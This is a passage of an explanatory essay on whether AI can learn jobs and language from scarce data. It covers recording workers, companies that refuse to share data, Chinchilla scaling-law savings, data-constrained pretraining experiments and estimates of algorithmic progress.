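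Once it has an efficient algorithm, AI still needs some real data for each job. Davidson imagines 1,000 people in every occupation recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months:

1,000 × 4 months = 4,000 months ≈ 333 years.

He rounds this to 300 years of experience. Its value depends on how efficiently the AI learns, which the table compares with a person.

| Experience the AI needs to learn a job | What 333 years of recordings are worth in human experience |
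|---|---|
| As much as a person | 333 years |
| 100 times as much | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 times as much | 4 months |
| 100,000 times as much | About a day |

A hundredfold gap might therefore be tolerable for many jobs, but a gap of a hundred thousand would make the recordings almost useless.

The recordings would also cover many people, but each for only a few months. An accountant who records from May to August may not prepare year-end accounts in that time, and a manager's decision may take years to succeed or fail. If a job involves learning from such results, watching a thousand people for four months doesn't replace watching one person for ten years. Some skills are specific to one role at one company, and Davidson expects AI to learn these by shadowing the person who does the job, as an apprentice would.

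Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera, describing their work aloud and answering the AI's questions. He told Transformer that a company would probably need months of such data just to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that people would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Transformer adds that such recordings are probably too unstructured for current methods. Davidson replies that people also learn from messy data, so an algorithm that learns as well as they do should be able to use it too.

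AI may also need to try things for itself. Transformer reports that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars to show how slow this can be. The developers' approach resembled AlphaZero's self-play, but it took decades instead of hours because they had to keep each trial safe. An algorithm that learned from fewer trials would shorten the process, but it couldn't speed up a trial whose result takes a year to appear.

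Reed's more basic objection is that better sample efficiency can't help where no data exists. Bouchard made a similar point about therapists and negotiators. Reed compares learning from what people write about a job with training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Some information, such as whether customers will buy a new product, doesn't exist until someone acts. This is a strong argument against expecting AI to master every job before it leaves the data centre, but a weaker one against Davidson, who expects companies to collect this data outside the data centre after the explosion.

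### Companies that refuse to share

Many companies may not allow the recordings. If a company's data gives it an advantage over its competitors, sharing that data with an AI developer could destroy the advantage. Firms that sell AI to businesses now promise never to train on their customers' data.

Davidson thinks developers could offer companies enough money to share their data. A model that learned from the data could earn far more across the economy than the company could alone, so the developer could pay more than the company's expected future profits, perhaps in the developer's own shares. He puts more weight on exclusive deals, in which the developer trains a model on one company's data and lets only that company use it. This would protect the company's advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than if it could combine data from many companies.

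A footnote in the Forethought newsletter shows why a data sale might fail even when everyone could gain. Three companies in the sandwich industry each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9, or $3 each if split equally. If only two sold, it would earn $5, but the holdout would control the only missing data and could take $4 of that. The other two would be left with $1 between them, down from $2. Each company therefore does better by being the last to hold out, and no two want to sell without the third. Davidson isn't sure how realistic the example is.

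Companies might also refuse because their owners want to keep running them, their employees don't want to train their replacements, or they don't trust the developer to keep its promises. Davidson doesn't think legal barriers are that strong, since companies already store sensitive data with cloud providers, but he says they could cause real delays in heavily regulated industries. Competition should weaken the other objections, because once one company in an industry automates its work, its rivals will find it hard to keep refusing. A hospital or government department with no rivals could refuse for much longer.

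Reed believes that data owners have far more power than they realise and should use it. He also suggests that AI companies may take over one industry at a time, doing the work themselves to get the data they need. They would avoid negotiating with data owners, but would first have to build or buy a business in each industry.

### Davidson's forecasts

Davidson would be surprised if data shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long. He guesses that within a year after the explosion, AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries. He doesn't derive either judgement from a model. The factor of two also excludes any delay before AI matches human researchers, which is when he thinks data shortages are most likely to matter.

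In his example, the explosion would otherwise take 5 months, so doubling its length would add only 5 more. AI could then go from matching human AI researchers to automating most competitive work in less than two years. Reed told Transformer that repeated small delays in collecting and using data would extend the takeoff by several years.

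## Whether more parameters and compute can replace data

Knoche and Davidson both expect computing power to make up for scarce data. Scaling laws give an estimate of how much less text larger models could need. Since 2025, several groups have tested how much more models can learn from a small corpus with more computing power.

### What the Chinchilla law allows

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their errors. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, write this formula, known as the Chinchilla law, as

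L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. A model with a loss of 3 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among e³, or about 20, equally likely tokens. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, each used once. Even with unlimited parameters and data, a loss of E would remain, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. A/N^a is the extra loss from too small a model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from too little text. The exponents a and b determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

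Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against data. At the best split, a 1 per cent increase in either would reduce the loss by the same amount, which means that

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

The model-size term is then b/a times as large as the data term. If the model had unlimited parameters, the size term would vanish, and the data term could grow by that amount without raising the loss. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that the unlimited model needs,

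B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b, so

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

DeepMind's original exponents were 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. With these exponents, the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82, so the data could shrink by a factor of 8.5, close to the tenfold figure in Patel's June essay. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law to DeepMind's results and got exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. With those, the data could shrink by a factor of 7.

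Patel's figure leaves out overtrained models. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that developers who want a model to be cheap to run now use around 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the 20 that the Chinchilla law recommends. The extra text makes the data term smaller by a factor of 100^b but leaves the size term unchanged. Unlimited parameters would therefore free up much more room, and the data could shrink by a factor of

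(1 + (b/a) × 100^b)^(1/b).

| Fit | a | b | Saving for a compute-optimal model | Saving for a model overtrained a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times | 140 times |
| Refit, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7 times | 180 times |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times | 330 times |

The last row uses the exponents that Qin and colleagues fitted to their own models. All the savings are calculated from fitted exponents, not measured in experiments.

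Much of the larger saving comes from avoiding overtraining. With the original exponents, a compute-optimal model could match the overtrained one with 16 times less data, and unlimited parameters would then reduce the data by another factor of 8.5. The developer used the extra data because a small model costs less to run. The largest models are probably much closer to compute-optimal. With the 5 trillion parameters that Patel assumes, even 100 trillion tokens would be only 20 per parameter, so his tenfold figure is about right for these models.

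Neither reduction in data comes near the human figure. Cutting the data by a factor of 100,000 would multiply the data term by 100,000^0.28, or about 25. Even with unlimited parameters, that term could grow only 1.8-fold in a compute-optimal model and 4-fold in the overtrained one without raising the loss. If the law holds for networks as large as the brain, the brain's size explains only a small part of the gap.

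### Repeating the same text

The fitted numbers in the Chinchilla law depend on the training method as well as the text. The law assumes that the model sees each token once, under ordinary settings, so they measure how much a model learns from each token when trained this way. A better method could have a smaller B or a larger b, and then the limits above would no longer apply.

Kim and colleagues at Stanford looked for such a method. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, fewer than the roughly 280 million a person encounters by age eighteen, and treated computing power as unlimited.

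The usual response to a shortage of text is to train a larger model and go through the text several times. This works until the model overfits, meaning it memorises the training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Even when Kim and colleagues chose the best number of passes for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Their best loss with this recipe was 3.75, equivalent to choosing among about 43 equally likely tokens.

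They got much better results by increasing weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the data keeps pushing it up, which makes it harder for the model to memorise accidents of the text. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the best value for the two largest models was 3.2, over 30 times higher. With the right setting for each size, the loss fell steadily as models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, following

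L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

with N in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters, the size term is only about 0.035, so a single model of any size would barely improve on that. The limit is 3.43, or a choice among about 31 tokens.

Kim and colleagues got below this limit by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. The models in such an ensemble start from different random parameters and process the text in different orders, so they learn somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the limit for a single model of any size.

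Averaging an unlimited number of these small models would reach a loss of 3.34. Training each model for more passes over the data, with weaker weight decay, lowered that limit to 3.27. These changes make each model overfit more, but averaging seems to cancel much of the harm.

| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Estimated limit of the loss | Data saving at the limit | Best saving without extrapolation |
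|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text, ordinary weight decay | 3.75 | none | none |
| One model, strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | not reported | not reported |
| Ensemble of ever larger models | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

Each savings figure is how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. The 3.75-fold figure is the most reliable evidence for ensembles, because Kim and colleagues trained the five 1.4-billion-parameter models behind it. The 5.17-fold figure depends on one curve fitted to the results of other curves.

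Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a data term for each recipe. The exponents were nearly the same, between 0.23 and 0.24. With an exponent that small, lowering the coefficient B by about a third cuts the data needed fivefold, since 5.17^0.235 is about 1.5. But a 100,000-fold cut would require a B about 15 times smaller. A recipe with a larger exponent would be more valuable because its savings would grow with the corpus, but Kim and colleagues found no sign of one.

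### What the savings cost

By Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb, each of the five large models makes about 16 passes through the text. Training all of them takes

6 × 1.4 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁸ × 16 × 5 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations,

which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-4. The cost would rise steeply with more text. The same proportions applied to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would call for five models with 105 trillion parameters each and about 8 × 10²⁹ operations, nearly 40,000 times GPT-4's training. Developers can therefore afford this recipe for a scarce kind of text, but not for the corpora they use in pretraining.

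An ensemble also takes more compute to run, because every model in it must make a prediction. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate others, avoids most of this extra compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained a single model on both the new text and the original. This model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement. Surprisingly, a model trained this way also improved when the new text came from a single model of the same size.

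The largest saving came from continuing to train a pretrained model, which is closer to marginal sample efficiency. Kim and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 per cent on three maths tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 per cent. They report this as 17.5 times less data.

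That comparison probably makes the ensemble look better than it is, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the dataset's original settings. With 4 billion tokens, updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised a single model's average from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent, and the same change might have helped the model trained on 73 billion. Four billion tokens is also about 14 times as much language as a person has encountered by age eighteen, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn maths from as few examples as a student.

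### A contest with 100 million tokens

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest to see how much a model can learn from 100 million tokens of web text. That is about 75 million words, a little less than Knoche's estimate for a twelve-year-old. Entrants in the unlimited track may use up to 64 Nvidia H100 chips for a week, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. The contest builds on Kim and colleagues' results. The first entry, in February 2026, used strong weight decay and reached a loss of 3.402 in 47 minutes on eight chips, for about $12.

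On 19 March, Q Labs claimed that an ensemble of ten models, with 1.8 billion parameters each and 18 billion in total, matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens while using a tenth of the data. Averaging the models' outputs accounted for only part of the improvement. Each model after the first also learned partly by imitating the one before it. Halfway through training, the models began running some of their layers several times for each token, which adds computation without adding parameters.

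By 23 April, the Q Labs record had fallen to 3.001, with a run that took 68 hours on 32 chips. According to the contest's rules, one hour on eight chips is about 100 times the computation of a single ordinary pass, so the record run took about 27,000 times the computation of that pass. An ordinary run on 12 times the text, with a model 12 times larger, would take 144 times as much as the single pass. The record run therefore used roughly 190 times as much computation as training on more text would have.

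In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (June 2026) reached a loss of 2.987 in the same setting and estimated that their method reduced the data needed by a factor of 12.9. They avoid training every model in the ensemble from scratch. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, starts high, falls over two passes through the data, and then jumps back up. At the end of each cycle they save a copy of the model, and the next jump pushes the parameters towards a different solution. After the first few cycles, each copy also learns from the previous one.

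A model can learn from a predecessor trained on the same text because the predecessor gives a probability for every token, while the text gives only the token that actually came next. If the predecessor gives "sofa" almost the same probability as "couch", the new model learns that the two words are similar, which might otherwise take many more examples. The new model gets more out of the information already in the text, though it receives no new information about the world.

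Mandal and colleagues chose how much weight to give each copy by testing on a small set of additional text, so the method uses slightly more than 100 million tokens. After only about 56 passes, it matched a strong ensemble trained for 256. This saved computation, not data, because both methods used the same training text. Increasing the total from 256 to 960 passes raised the data saving only from about 12 times to 12.9 times.

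Repeated testing on the same unseen text could also make the gains look larger than they are, because entrants keep whatever changes suit that text. On Hacker News, someone who appears to be from the project acknowledged the risk but said each test reveals very little about the text. Results on other tests are reassuring, since Mandal and colleagues found a somewhat larger data saving, averaging 16-fold, across three sets of questions about science and everyday physics.

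The best ensemble still scored only 49 per cent on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. A model that learns as much from 100 million tokens as an ordinary model learns from a billion isn't very capable, because ordinary models trained on a billion tokens aren't very capable.

### Choosing a fair baseline

Q Labs measures the contest recipe's 12.9-fold saving against an ordinary training run, whereas Kim and colleagues measure their recipe's 5.17-fold saving against a baseline that already repeats the text and uses the best model size. The contest recipe is therefore not necessarily more than twice as good.

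Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that a weak baseline can make another method look better at learning from scarce text than it is. Several researchers had found that diffusion language models, which fill in randomly hidden words instead of predicting one token after another, learn more from limited data. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with 100 million tokens and ordinary weight decay, getting a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the next-token model. With strong weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42, respectively, and the diffusion model's advantage disappeared.

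Hiding words still helped a little. Xu and colleagues trained the usual kind of model on both the original text and copies with some words hidden, which takes about twice the computation per step. They estimate that this improved the model as much as having 1.3 times the text, on top of the gain from strong weight decay.

They also found that the Chinchilla law fits poorly when models repeat a small corpus. Because the law adds separate terms for parameters and data, it predicts that halving the text will raise the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. In their experiments, the shortage of text hurt large models more. The limits calculated from the law are therefore least reliable for huge models trained on very little text, which is the case we would need them for in a comparison with the brain.

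### Whether the savings last on larger corpora

If the savings found with 100 or 200 million tokens also held at 15 trillion, developers could get several times more from the text they already have. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest the savings would hold, since the exponent is nearly the same for every recipe. But their largest corpus was 1.6 billion tokens, almost 10,000 times smaller than 15 trillion.

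Qin and colleagues covered a wider range. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion different tokens, and their experiments took more than 250,000 hours of H100 time. They measured how many new tokens a repeated token is worth, and replaced D in the Chinchilla law with

D + η × D′,

where D′ is the number of repeated tokens and η their value compared with new ones. The value η starts near 1 and falls with each pass, so even unlimited repetition makes a corpus worth only a certain multiple of its real size.

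For a model with 600 million parameters, their fitted constants give a multiple of about 23 at 200 million tokens, 5 at 12 billion and 3.7 at 30 billion. At 15 trillion tokens, it would be only about 1.2, and making the model larger would hardly change it. That last figure extrapolates 500-fold beyond their data, and the constants are very uncertain, but the decline is clear within the range they tested.

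Repetition helps most when a model has too little training text to learn common patterns well. A corpus of trillions of tokens already contains many examples of those patterns. A model trained on it mostly lacks rare facts, which another pass over the same text can't supply. Qin and colleagues didn't test ensembles, so their results don't directly contradict Kim and colleagues'. But the results make it risky to assume that a tenfold saving at 100 million tokens would carry over to the largest corpora.

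### Letting a model write more text

Developers can also use computing power to make new training text from existing text. Qin and colleagues had a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrite each document up to 16 times, for instance as a list of questions and answers or as a table. At 20 tokens per parameter, rewriting helped more than repetition for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters and less for those with more than about 190 million. Extrapolating from their results, they expect rewriting to stop helping once models reach about 7 billion parameters.

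The rewriting model had learned from trillions of tokens, so some of the benefit may have come from its training data rather than the small corpus. Qin and colleagues also did not include the rewriting in their figures for training computation.

In bootstrapped pretraining, researchers train a model on pairs of related documents from the corpus, then have it write new documents related to the existing ones. This avoids bringing in knowledge from a larger model. The new documents could state connections that are only implicit in the corpus. Qin and colleagues fitted their limits only to repetition and rewriting, so the limits might not apply to this method.

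### Training on patterns before language

Another approach gives a model useful habits before it is trained on language, much as Knoche thinks people start with prior knowledge. One version uses cellular automata, which are grids of cells where a fixed rule repeatedly updates each cell based on its neighbours. The rule is a small random neural network, and a program turns the changing grid into a sequence of tokens. To predict the sequence, a model has to work out the hidden rule, a skill that might also help with language.

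Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) re-examined this idea in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*. They report that in the original work, Lee and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 164 million tokens from cellular automata before training it on language. This lowered the model's perplexity by 5.7 per cent. Perplexity is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

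Stern and colleagues reproduced most of the gain in a 400-million-parameter model. Training it on cellular automata before about 9 billion tokens of text lowered its perplexity by 5.4 per cent. They then changed only the size of the random numbers that represented each token at the start of training. This improved the model trained only on text by 9 per cent, and with the same change, training on cellular automata first made no difference.

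Stern and colleagues also tested whether such patterns help when text is scarce. If the extra training didn't reduce the computation available for language, both cellular automata and sequences of nested brackets helped at 50 and 100 million tokens of text. With the best settings, the benefit disappeared by a billion tokens, as one would expect of prior knowledge, which matters most before the learner has much evidence. The gains at 50 and 100 million tokens are more relevant to comparing machines with children, but Stern and colleagues don't report them as a reduction in the text needed.

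With the same total computation, training on synthetic patterns first never produced a lower loss on natural text than training only on natural text. With only 100 million tokens of text and 10¹⁸ operations, repeating the text worked better. The same was true of a much longer run, in which an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens.

One possible reason is that the models began forgetting the patterns as soon as language training started. Mixing in the patterns throughout training prevented this but didn't clearly improve predictions of natural text. Stern and colleagues therefore leave open whether a better way of mixing in synthetic data could reduce the amount of natural text needed for training.

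### Learning without any natural data

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) went further in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, using no human text for training. One network writes short computer programs, and another learns to predict their output. Both start with random parameters. The first network is rewarded when a program teaches the second something that builds on its recent learning, because rewarding programs for being hard to predict would have encouraged it to produce random noise.

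The program writer found the Fibonacci sequence by round 512 of training, but choosing programs at random would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. The second network also learned to reverse strings and add numbers from examples in its prompt, without being trained on those tasks.

Its predictions of real text, images and music improved steadily as the researchers added computing power. They conclude that some of what a model usually learns from natural data consists of general patterns, such as copying and nesting, that it could learn from computation instead. The rest consists of facts about the world, which a model can't discover by inspecting programs. They write the loss with separate data terms for the two kinds of information:

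L = E + A/N^a + B/D_c^b + C/D_u^c.

D_c is the amount of information about the particular world that produced the data, and D_u is the amount of general structure. Self-play can increase D_u without limit but leaves D_c at zero.

We don't know how much of a model's need for text comes from missing general structure and how much from missing facts. Computing power could replace much of that text if the need comes mostly from missing structure, but only a little if it comes mostly from missing facts. Cowsik and colleagues didn't continue training their networks on language, so they couldn't measure how much text self-play would save.

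Their networks had fewer than 25 million parameters and trained on up to 34 billion tokens of program output. That comes to about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations for the largest predicting network alone, five times what Stern and colleagues used in their main comparison at 100 million tokens. The self-play method also wasn't completely independent of natural data, because its training settings were chosen by checking predictions of real text and DNA. On text and code, training on artificial grammars worked better than self-play.

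### The savings beside the gap

Only some of these methods have a measured data saving.

| Method | Data saving | Compared with | Text used | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 times, or 5.17 at the estimated limit | Best ordinary recipe with repeated text | 200 million tokens | Five models, about 16 passes each |
| Repeated snapshots and distillation | 12.9 times | Ordinary training run | 100 million tokens | 960 passes in total |
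| Ensemble for further maths training | 17.5 times | One model with the original settings | 4 billion tokens | Eight models, several passes each |
| Hiding some of the words | 1.3 times | Strong weight decay | 200 to 400 million tokens | About twice as much per step |

Multiplying all the figures would count the same improvements several times. The contest recipe in the second row already includes strong weight decay and averaging, so its 12.9-fold saving includes much of the saving in the first row. Both recipes also use far more parameters per token than the Chinchilla law recommends, so their savings already include part of the 8.5-fold saving from larger models. The maths result comes from a model that had already been pretrained, so it provides little evidence about learning from scratch.

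The gain from hiding words is the best candidate for multiplying by the gains from other methods, because Xu and colleagues measured it on top of strong weight decay. But they didn't test hiding words in an ensemble, where it might help less because ensembling also reduces overfitting.

Correcting overtraining is separate from making better use of a small corpus, so the two savings might multiply. For a model overtrained a hundredfold, the 16-fold saving from a compute-optimal split and the 12.9-fold saving from the contest would combine to about 210-fold, shrinking a 100,000-fold gap to nearly 500-fold. For a model that was already compute-optimal, only the 12.9-fold saving would apply, and the gap would shrink to about 8,000-fold.

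Even an unrealistically generous calculation leaves a factor of more than 100 unexplained. Multiplying the 140-fold saving that the original exponents allow an overtrained model by 5.17 for ensembles and 1.3 for hidden words gives only about 940. If the benefits shrink on larger corpora, as Qin and colleagues found, the unexplained factor is much larger. Prior knowledge, experience other than language, or a better learning algorithm would have to account for it, unless people need less text partly because they never learn most of what a language model knows.

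## Whether past progress has made models need less data

The recipes for scarce text use more computing power so that they need less data. Most developers have wanted the opposite, so the usual estimates of "algorithmic progress" measure savings in computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Anson Ho later reviewed such estimates for the research organisation Epoch AI and found central values ranging from a 3-fold to a 20-fold reduction in computation a year. His own best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

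If these figures measured sample efficiency, progress at tenfold a year would close a hundred-thousand-fold gap in five years. But a change can save computation while using more text, as the Chinchilla law did. Developers had been following an earlier scaling law that favoured large models and little data, and GPT-3 trained on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter, not the Chinchilla law's 20. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that this correction cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023. A training run with C operations and R tokens per parameter uses

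D = √(C × R/6) tokens.

Dividing C by 3.7 while raising R from 1.7 to 20 multiplies the amount of text needed by about 1.8. The correction counts as a large gain in efficiency even though the model needs more text for the same performance. By the same measure, the recipes for scarce text would count as a loss of efficiency.

Better data also counts as progress. If a developer filters out spam, a model reaches the same score with fewer tokens and less computation, but it learns no more from each remaining page than it did before. Distillation has an even larger effect. According to Ho's review, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training computation. Estimates usually count only the student's computation, although the student benefits from all the data the teacher was trained on.

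### Effective parameters and effective data

Ho and colleagues did try to find out which resource the new methods were saving. They started from the Chinchilla law and let each parameter and each token become more valuable over time:

L = A/(N × e^(gt))^a + B/(D × e^(ht))^b.

Here t is the number of years since a chosen starting date, N × e^(gt) is the number of effective parameters, and D × e^(ht) is the amount of effective data. If h were 0.7, the same number of tokens would provide about twice as much effective data with each passing year. Their preferred version leaves out the unavoidable loss E, because their data gave a poor estimate of it. They fitted the formula to published results from about 200 models on two collections of Wikipedia articles and one of older, mostly newspaper text.

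The fit attributes almost everything to data. The value of a parameter hardly changed, while the data term shrank by a little under 4 per cent a year. Since the fitted exponent b was only 0.030, that small fall corresponds to

h = 0.038/0.030 ≈ 1.27,

so a token became about 3.5 times as valuable each year. Over nine years the factor would be around 90,000. Taken literally, developers would have gained almost as much sample efficiency as separates today's models from people.

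Nobody has demonstrated anything close to that. Ho and colleagues point out that their dataset doesn't contain even a 10,000-fold saving in computation, and the best measured methods for training on scarce text save data by a factor of about ten. The result also depends heavily on the exponent. With DeepMind's original exponent of 0.28, the same yearly fall in the data term would make a token only 15 per cent more valuable each year. A different exponent would also have changed the fitted yearly fall, so 15 per cent isn't a better estimate, but it shows that the factor of 3.5 is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

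The estimated split between parameters and data is even less reliable. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamples of their models, a higher rate of improvement for parameters came with a lower rate for data, and neither rate differed significantly from zero. Only the combined saving in computation was fairly stable. Ho writes in the review that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the improvement to parameters instead. Even a reliable split wouldn't show whether models learn more from each page or developers choose better pages.

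The fit is more informative about how much scale contributed. Between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, larger models account for 63 per cent of the improvement in predicting text, more data for 30 per cent, and more effective use of data for 7 per cent. Ho and colleagues offer these point estimates only as an illustration.

Findings from other kinds of AI are mixed. Erdil and Besiroglu studied image recognition with a similar method and found that most algorithmic progress saved computation rather than data. In reinforcement learning, however, Florian Dorner measured sample efficiency directly. He found, as Ho and colleagues report, that the practice needed to reach a given score in Atari games and simulated control tasks halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task. Every algorithm learned from the same games, so developers couldn't have improved the result by buying better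 data. This is the best historical evidence that sample efficiency can rise quickly when researchers aim for it, although these systems began far behind people.

### Old recipes on new data

To separate the effect of newer models from that of newer data, researchers need to train old models on new data and new models on old data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, proposed this experiment and expected data to account for most of the gains. Patel and J. Han published a small version of it in September 2026.

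For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public corpus, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained all 49 combinations with about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations each, and some also with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹. Because a model's loss depends on the text it has to predict, they compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

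At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data had the same effect as 12.0 times more computation, and six years of better recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times more. Patel and Han divide the first figure by the second and conclude that data contributed 3.24 times as much. Since such gains multiply, comparing their logarithms is fairer, and by that measure data contributed about two thirds of the total gain.

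The two improvements also overlap. Changing the recipe and the corpus together cut the computation needed 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying their separate savings of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold. Patel and Han consider the improvements mostly independent, because adding a fixed bonus for each recipe and each corpus explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. The effects on scores may be mostly independent, but that doesn't justify multiplying the savings in computation.

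The 3.7-fold gain from recipes comes closest to measuring whether models have become better learners. If a compute-optimal developer uses that gain to cut parameters and text by the same factor, each falls by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9. On this estimate, six years of published improvements to models roughly halved the text needed for the same score.

The experiment is too small to settle the matter. Its largest budget is about two million times smaller than the estimate for GPT-4. Patel and Han ran each combination in the main grid only once, so chance may have affected individual scores, though they repeated the runs behind the 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold figures. A later recipe, GPT-NeoX, did worse than GPT-2 at the largest budget. One later corpus, the Pile, also did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because it includes patents, medical papers and computer code, which help little on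 these tests.

Larger models might benefit less from better data, because they can learn from mediocre pages as well as good ones. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations in which most older web corpora were within a factor of three of one another, although the claimed gain from the study's own new corpus was tenfold. But larger models might benefit more from better recipes. Patel and Han think the main achievement of research on models was to make enormous training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable, and a small experiment can't measure that.

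### What counts as better data

Part of the gain from data comes from training on text that resembles the test material. Millidge argues that newer models have been prepared for the tests in a way that older ones were not. His example is Qwen 3, which has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes most of the difference to text written or selected to teach mathematics, programming and how to answer factual questions, and he suspects that Llama 2 would do better on questions about obscure internet forums.

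Ho finds the argument persuasive but isn't sure the numbers support it, because some estimates meant to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still show very fast progress. He thinks better data is probably the best explanation for the most recent gains, which came without much growth in training computation.

Byrnes makes a similar division in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks that, apart from the Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. Patel and Han's later result for recipes, 24 per cent a year, is close. Byrnes counts better data separately, along with methods for handling long prompts and engineering that makes fuller use of the chips. He expects the engineering gains to run out, since a chip can't be more than 100 per cent busy. Reinforcement learning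 and other changes that give models new abilities don't fit a measure of efficiency.

He checks his account against nanochat, Karpathy's small open language model. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes suggests how this 600-fold saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
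| Cheaper hardware | 6 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 times |
| Fuller use of the chips | 2.5 times |
| Better data | 8 times |

Byrnes didn't test the breakdown, and he has no experience training language models. One commenter listed more than a dozen recent techniques that his main source hadn't tested, including the Muon optimiser, which may give a twofold improvement by itself. Byrnes raised his estimate in response to such comments.

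Another commenter objected to separating data from algorithms, because when AlphaGo Zero plays itself, a better algorithm produces better data. To judge sample efficiency, though, we only need to know whether the data had to come from outside the system. Although self-play needs no human games and a corpus of expert answers needs many experts, both can appear in the estimates as the same reduction in computation.

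### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested individual inventions by removing them from a small Transformer. Most saved less than half of the computation. Compared with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, all the tested changes together reduced computation 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold reduction predicted by multiplying their separate savings. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total reduction of 22,000-fold over the period.

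Gundlach and colleagues explain most of this difference by the growth in computing power. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^−p for a Transformer and C^−q for an LSTM, with p larger than q. The factor by which the Transformer saves computation is then proportional to

C^(1 − q/p),

where C is the computation the LSTM uses. The saving grows as developers train larger models, even if nobody improves the Transformer. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

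At the training budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers would have given a 352-fold saving. Multiplying this by the 3.7-fold saving from the Chinchilla correction and a 2.6-fold saving from the remaining inventions gives a total of about 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. These estimates extrapolate a long way, since the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the experiments' budgets were roughly 100,000 times smaller than those of 2023. Small experiments could also miss inventions that only help large models.

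That still leaves a factor of 6.5 between this total and the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Some readers concluded that better data must explain the rest, but a co-author of the Gundlach paper replied that it makes no such claim. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and name several other possible causes, including errors in their own scaling exponents. The size of the gap depends on the analysis, since an earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930-fold, which left a factor of about 3. Both groups also measured how well models predict text, while much of the work on data aims to improve models' answers to questions.

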